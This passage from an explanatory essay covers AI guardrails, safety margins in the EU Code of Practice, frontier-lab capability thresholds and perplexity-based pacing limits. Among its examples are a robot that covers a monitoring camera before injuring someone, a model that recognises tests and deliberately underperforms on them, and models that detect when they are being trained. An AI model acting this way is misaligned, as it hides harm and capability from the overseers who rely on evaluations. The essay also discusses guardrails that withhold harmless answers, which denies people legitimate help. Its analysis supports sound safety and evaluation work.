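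The guardrail needs data about which outcomes are harmful, though it doesn't need a written rule that defines harm. Bengio and colleagues leave the source of these data to future work. There are plenty of records of traffic injuries but none of a kind of catastrophe that has never happened, so the estimate for such a catastrophe has to come from the theories' account of related events and from the prior.

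The records can also be wrong. Suppose a camera records whether a robot injures anyone. One theory predicts when injuries happen, and another predicts when the camera records them. As long as the camera works, both theories predict the same data, so the evidence cannot favor either. If the robot covers the camera and then injures someone, the data fit the second theory better, and the first theory, though true, loses weight, perhaps a great deal.

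With a small enough α, both theories very probably stay in the plausible set until the camera first fails. If the true theory counts covering the camera as harm, the guardrail can block the robot's first attempt, which is an advantage of keeping several theories instead of only the most likely one. But a camera that breaks by accident could cause the same errors in the guardrail as a covered one, and blocking the robot's actions would not prevent that.

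### Pessimistic agents and guaranteed safe AI

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, had earlier built this kind of caution into the agent itself. Their idealised agent considers a set of plausible models of the world and picks the plan whose worst result across those models is best. They prove that, if one of the models is true, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will very probably not cause an event of a kind that has never happened before. The designer doesn't have to list the events to avoid.

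An agent this cautious would hardly explore, so Cohen and Hutter let it hand control to a mentor, such as a person. They prove that, over time, the agent does at least about as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. A guardrail that only blocks actions can't hand over control in this way, and Bengio and colleagues suggest that adding a mentor might help. The proof still requires the true model to be among those the agent considers, and the calculations are far beyond any real computer.

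*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a wider programme that both proposals fit. They argue that once AI systems pass some level of risk or capability, developers should have to show that they are safe, as the builders of other safety-critical systems do. A guaranteed safe system has a world model, a specification of what is unacceptable, and a verifier that checks actions or plans against both. In the guardrail of Bengio and colleagues, the weighted theories are the world model, the definition of harm is the specification, and the test of the bound is the verifier.

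Bolton's objection to statistical methods, that they assume the model is correct, applies here too. Keeping many theories reduces this problem, but someone still has to choose the theories and the prior.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) raises a different objection. It considers a language model that can produce any text. A guard program can block all of the model's forbidden outputs and pass all the permitted ones only if some algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy. No algorithm can do this for a policy such as "never write a program that runs forever". A guard that blocks every program that runs forever must also block infinitely many programs that eventually stop.

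This rules out a general guarantee of perfect guardrails, but it doesn't refute the cautious bound, which allows a failure probability of δ and doesn't guarantee that every safe action will pass. The theorem suggests that better engineering will never completely remove overcaution for some policies, but it doesn't show how often errors would occur in practice.

### LawZero's Scientist AI

In June 2025, Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit research organisation in Montreal, with $40 million from philanthropic donors. Its main project, Scientist AI, is built around a Predictor that estimates whether statements are true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the theory behind it.

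LawZero plans to label most training text as a claim that someone made, and to use a separate format for facts such as measurements and mathematical proofs. This is meant to keep the Predictor from simply learning what people would write, because it then has to explain why people make a claim, which includes estimating whether the claim is true. Developers must never reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers on the world, since that could teach it to pursue its own goals.

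Before the system releases an answer, the Predictor estimates the probability of harm with and without its release. The guardrail withholds the answer if the difference in log-odds reaches a threshold, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, so the system gives no answer.

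A limit on log-odds works like a safety factor because it restricts how many times larger the odds of harm may become. A threshold of 0.7 blocks an answer that raises the chance of harm from one in a million to a little over two in a million, but allows one that raises it from 30% to 45%. Small increases can also add up, so 1,000 answers that each raised the log-odds by 0.01 could together raise a risk of one in a million to about 2%. The paper therefore treats the safety of the whole series of answers as a separate assumption.

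Unlike the 2024 proposal, this guardrail uses a Predictor that estimates the chance of harm by averaging over all theories, weighted by the posterior, and the designer allows for error by choosing a cautious threshold. In the example with theories A, B and C, an ideal Predictor would put the chance of harm at 1.2%, even if C were true and the real chance were 90%. The new design doesn't require finding the most cautious plausible theory, but it gives up the direct protection against an unlikely theory that turns out to be true.

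The paper's main theorem concerns a different danger, that training produces a Predictor whose errors help to bring about a serious harm. It limits the probability of this to

C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among untrained ones with similar accuracy, and C limits how much training can increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. In practice, nobody can calculate either number. Tests could show that R is too large by finding many dangerous Predictors, but they can't prove that it is small.

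Bengio, Richardson and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot causes such harm only if its guardrail misjudges 100 messages to each of 100 users. If each error had an independent probability of 1%, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. This is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. I think the example makes the danger look much too remote, because a network that has learned to overlook one kind of manipulation could make all 10,000 errors for the same reason.

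The guardrail makes the system less useful whenever it withholds a harmless answer, although LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be true of the training, which aims only at accurate predictions. The safety case excludes deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes and agents that developers build on top of the Predictor.

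LawZero has also published experiments on existing models. Its *Research* page describes one in which language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity, often with perfect accuracy. One of these disturbances is a common training technique, so the researchers discuss whether a model could use it to tell that it is being trained.

LawZero has not yet shown a working Scientist AI. The 2026 paper specifies what labeling the training text must achieve, but gives no finished algorithm for it. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' AI systems. Critics doubt that the approach will work as well in practice as on paper, and warn that it may arrive too late to matter because leading models are improving quickly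 and are expensive to match.

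## Frontier models: the safety margin in the EU Code of Practice

Before a guardrail checks an agent's individual actions, the developer has already decided whether the underlying model is safe enough to develop further or release. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm to public safety or society. In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice that sets out one way to comply. Its Safety and Security chapter requires developers to include a safety margin when deciding whether a model is safe enough, but does not specify how large the margin should be.

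### What the Code requires

Under Measure 4.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer sets tiers for each systemic risk, mainly according to what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached the highest one. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from an organisation that tests AI models, suggests a tier for cyberattacks. A model reaches this tier when it succeeds half of the time at hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours.

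The developer then decides whether each risk is acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin". The margin must be appropriate for the risk and allow for three kinds of uncertainty:

- **The sources of risk** may change, for example because the model's abilities improve after the assessment.
- **The assessments** may be wrong. Testers may not have brought out everything the model can do, and similar assessments may have been inaccurate in the past.
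- **The mitigations** may fail, because someone gets round the safeguards or switches them off.

If a risk is unacceptable, or foreseeably will be soon, Measure 4.2 requires the developer to withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess the risk again before going ahead.

Measure 7.2 requires the developer to give the EU's AI Office a detailed justification for proceeding, including the safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The public may see only a summary. The Code also lets developers estimate risks in words such as "moderate" or "critical". A developer that uses such words cannot subtract a numerical margin from them, so it may also have to describe its margin in words.

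The Code is voluntary, and the European Commission describes it as guidance that adds no obligations to those in the Act. A developer that doesn't sign must still show that it complies with the Act in some other way. The Commission promised that, for the first year, it would treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine developers that break the Act's rules for these models, although models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

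### A score just below the tier

Suppose a developer's cyber tier begins at a 50% success rate on eight-hour challenges. A new model solves 44 of 100, so without a margin it is below the tier. But the test is known to understate ability, and the model will improve after release. The developer wants to be 95% sure that the true success rate will stay below 50% until the next assessment.

The table shows the highest test score that would meet this standard as the developer accounts for more doubts. All the allowances are invented, and the calculation assumes independent Gaussian errors.

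| Doubt added | Allowance | Highest acceptable score |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Just below 50% |
| Chance, with only 100 challenges | Standard error of 4 to 5 points | 42% |
| The test understates ability | 6 points, with a standard deviation of 3 | 35% |
| The model improves after release | 10 points, with a standard deviation of 4 | 23% |
| Users may get round the safeguards | Limit lowered from 50% to 45% | 19% |

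The second and third rows cover the assessment, the fourth covers the source of risk, and the last covers the mitigations. Safeguards affect how much ability is acceptable, though not what the model can do. In this example, the developer set the limit at 50% on the assumption that ordinary safeguards would stop most misuse, then lowered it because they may not.

A score of 44% is too high even if we allow only for chance. With the allowances for weak testing and later improvement added, the best estimate of the success rate before the next assessment is 44 + 6 + 10 = 60%, and the chance that it will exceed 50% is about 92%.

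The highest acceptable score also depends on how the developer combines the doubts. Expected errors add up in full, but independent random errors partly cancel. If the developer instead added together a 95% worst case for each of the first three doubts, the highest acceptable score in the fourth row would drop from 23% to 16%.

Frequent testing allows a smaller margin. The Code requires developers to finish a new assessment before releasing a deliberate change to a model. The allowance for later improvement then has to cover only users' gains from better tools and instructions. If those gains are 5 points with a standard deviation of 2, the score in the fourth row rises from 23% to 29%.

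### Why the scores are uncertain

Elicitation is the work of bringing out a model's full ability, which includes giving it good instructions, suitable tools and enough attempts. If a model solves a challenge in 20% of its attempts, a test that allows one attempt gives a success rate of 20%, but an attacker who can try ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once, assuming the attempts are independent. Outside testers may also have less time than users will, or may have access only to a version that refuses dangerous requests. The Code therefore requires developers to give some independent evaluators the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed.

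A test can also become too easy. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. METR's older benchmark measures tasks by how long they take a person, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half of the time. According to *My picture of the present in AI*, models have mostly outgrown it. If the longest task takes a person 16 hours and a model completes nearly all the tasks, its limit could be 20 hours or 200. The test can no longer show that the model is below a higher tier, and subtracting a few points from the result does not help.

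The third difficulty is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects this awareness to increase as models improve. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated.

Suppose a model can solve 50% of a set of dangerous tasks, but recognises 30% of them as tests and deliberately solves only 20% of those. It scores 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 20% = 41%. Using more tasks makes that figure more precise but leaves it 9 points too low.

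### Precautionary safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than it had established the model needed. Its policy at the time required the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard for models above certain capability thresholds. The standard also applied if Anthropic had not yet determined that a model was "sufficiently far below" a threshold. Anthropic therefore had to show that a model was safe enough for weaker safeguards, so greater uncertainty led to more protection.

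Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had prepared the safeguards in advance, although its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them. The safeguards included classifiers that check conversations in real time for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifiers might sometimes block legitimate questions. It also said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

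With this decision, outsiders cannot tell how large the safety margin is. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accuses the company of changing an earlier commitment. One reader discussing the post could not see how a model that has reached ASL-3 differs from one that Anthropic treats as if it had. The safeguards may be the same, but there is a margin only in the second case.

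OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological and chemical capability. A model meets the threshold for that rating if it could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model could do this and was taking a precautionary approach. OpenAI later gave gpt-5-thinking the same rating for the same reason.

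Some of the evidence came from very small tests. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reports that ChatGPT agent answered four of ten questions correctly on one biology benchmark, compared with 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier model o3. If the ten questions are a random sample of such problems, the 95% confidence interval for ChatGPT agent's accuracy is about 12% to 74%. That interval is too wide to establish whether the model had crossed a threshold, which gave OpenAI a good reason to act before it had proof.

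### Alert thresholds at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's framework defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards, and sets an alert threshold below them. In the framework's first version, in 2024, the company planned early warning tests that would leave "an adequate safety buffer" before a model reached such a level. A model that passes these tests crosses the alert threshold, and the company then prepares a response. The buffer is there because a model can keep improving between rounds of tests.

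The size of the buffer was not published, but the interval between tests was. According to *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework*, DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in computing power or every three months of fine-tuning. METR's template has developers test after every doubling of effective compute, which also counts gains in efficiency. Suppose each doubling raises a model's score by 4 points. A model tested at every doubling can then gain up to 4 points between tests, while one tested at every sixfold increase can gain about 10, so its developer needs a buffer about two and a half times as large.

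In April 2026, version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* added another early step, called Tracked Capability Levels. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that these levels lead to some assessment and mitigation once a risk becomes significant but before it is critical, and criticises definitions that are too vague to test. ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the cybersecurity alert threshold, according to its model card.

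All three companies have therefore acted before they were sure that a model was dangerous. But "sufficiently far below", "precautionary" and "an adequate safety buffer" are not quantities, so an outsider cannot use them to work out how close a model was to the limit.

### Should the margin be a number?

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and the companies generally had not set numerical limits on the risk they would tolerate. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* graded companies' safety practices more broadly. Anthropic had the highest overall grade and OpenAI led on risk assessment, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

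The main argument for requiring a number is that a regulator can check it. A developer under commercial pressure could leave almost no margin and still call it appropriate. If it had to report the margin as a number, such as 10 points, the AI Office could compare it with how much earlier models improved after release and with other developers' margins. Aircraft designers similarly have to justify any strength below 1.5 times the limit load, however much they trust their own calculations.

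The argument against a safety margin is that nobody knows how large it should be. Traditional safety factors in engineering are based on long experience of which structures stood and which fell, and there is no such record for AI-assisted catastrophes. A margin of 10 points can seem scientific even if the developer made it up. It may also be the wrong quantity, since 10 points on a test of hacking challenges has no known relation to the damage an attacker could do. Hansson argues that some dangers need a reserve because they cannot be given a meaningful probability, which supports having a margin but does not determine its size.

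*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (January 2026) proposes setting cyber thresholds with Bayesian networks, which model how uncertain quantities depend on one another. Suppose tests suggest a 30% chance that a model can carry out a certain attack. If it can, there is a 40% chance that attackers will get past its safeguards, and if they do, a 5% chance of serious damage within a year. The risk is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.6%. If the developer discovers that its tests failed to draw out the model's full capabilities and raises the first figure to 60%, the risk doubles to 1.2%, which would change the decision if the limit were 1%.

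This shows which doubts matter and lets others dispute each figure separately, but it doesn't make the figures reliable. The 5% in this example would probably come from expert judgement, and if the true value were 0.5% or 50%, the result would be wrong by a factor of ten.

A reasonable compromise is to require numbers where developers have data. They can calculate the effect of chance in a test, compare their own results with those of outside testers, and record how far earlier models' scores rose after release. The Code already calls for the margin to reflect the historical accuracy of similar assessments. With nine comparable past assessments, a developer could use the largest underestimate as its margin. Under conformal prediction, this would be enough for the tenth model with 90% probability, provided that the ten cases are exchangeable. Rapid progress makes exchangeability doubtful,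 so the developer would need to increase the margin and should state that the increase is a judgement.

### Limits based on pretraining loss

In late 2026 the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a different kind of limit, which doesn't require a test for each danger. Both companies had endorsed a letter asking for government help to build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if needed (Fortune, 2026). Pachocki then proposed measuring progress by pretraining loss, the same log loss used for image classifiers, averaged over the tokens of a text. A model that predicts unseen text better has a lower loss. The loss is also called log-perplexity, because perplexity is its exponential.

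*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage of OpenAI's proposal, under which developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements and would not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behavior to a specified standard. For example, they might first need a successor to monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Pachocki expects transformative new capabilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, but does not know what they will be or whether anyone is testing for them.

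The proposal's main attraction is that a loss limit holds back general progress, including in abilities that nobody has listed, whereas a capability tier protects only against dangers that somebody thought to test.

But measuring the loss precisely enough is difficult. If the figures are natural logarithms per token, a fall from 0.70 to 0.68 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct tokens rises from 49.7% to 50.7%. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI used only a small amount of unseen text.

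Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 120, but one company's software divides it into 160 tokens and the other's into 180. The loss per token is 0.75 for the first model and 0.67 for the second, so the first has not reached Pachocki's range and the second has passed it. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this difference. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily create a shared set of texts for the comparison.

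Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but raised three objections to relying on loss. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives the details in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

First, loss does not include the gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a loss limit would have stopped the weaker model first. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 also had roughly the same loss. A limit set when GPT-4o was new would have needed a 22-point margin on the capability measure to cover the gains from later training at that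 loss.

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could make the loss worse without making the model weaker. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never writes the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so the loss on ordinary text is infinite, yet the model could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss subtler ones, or be unsure whether an unusual training method counted as cheating.

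The third is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of producing models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan also wants developers to track the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

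In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how fast models would still improve under a loss limit. Among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading companies, which Ivanov stresses is far from certain, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress. A safety margin that would otherwise last six months might then last a year.

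Larsen and colleagues still favor Pachocki's proposal as one part of a wider scheme. They warn that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force, and could advance very quickly once it was lifted or someone broke it. They also think it plausible that further training of existing models could produce a superhuman AI researcher without reducing loss. They add that the proposal does not specify who would judge whether a company had crossed the limit. Pachocki also wanted to use other measurements, so the disagreement with Anthropic is smaller than it may seem.
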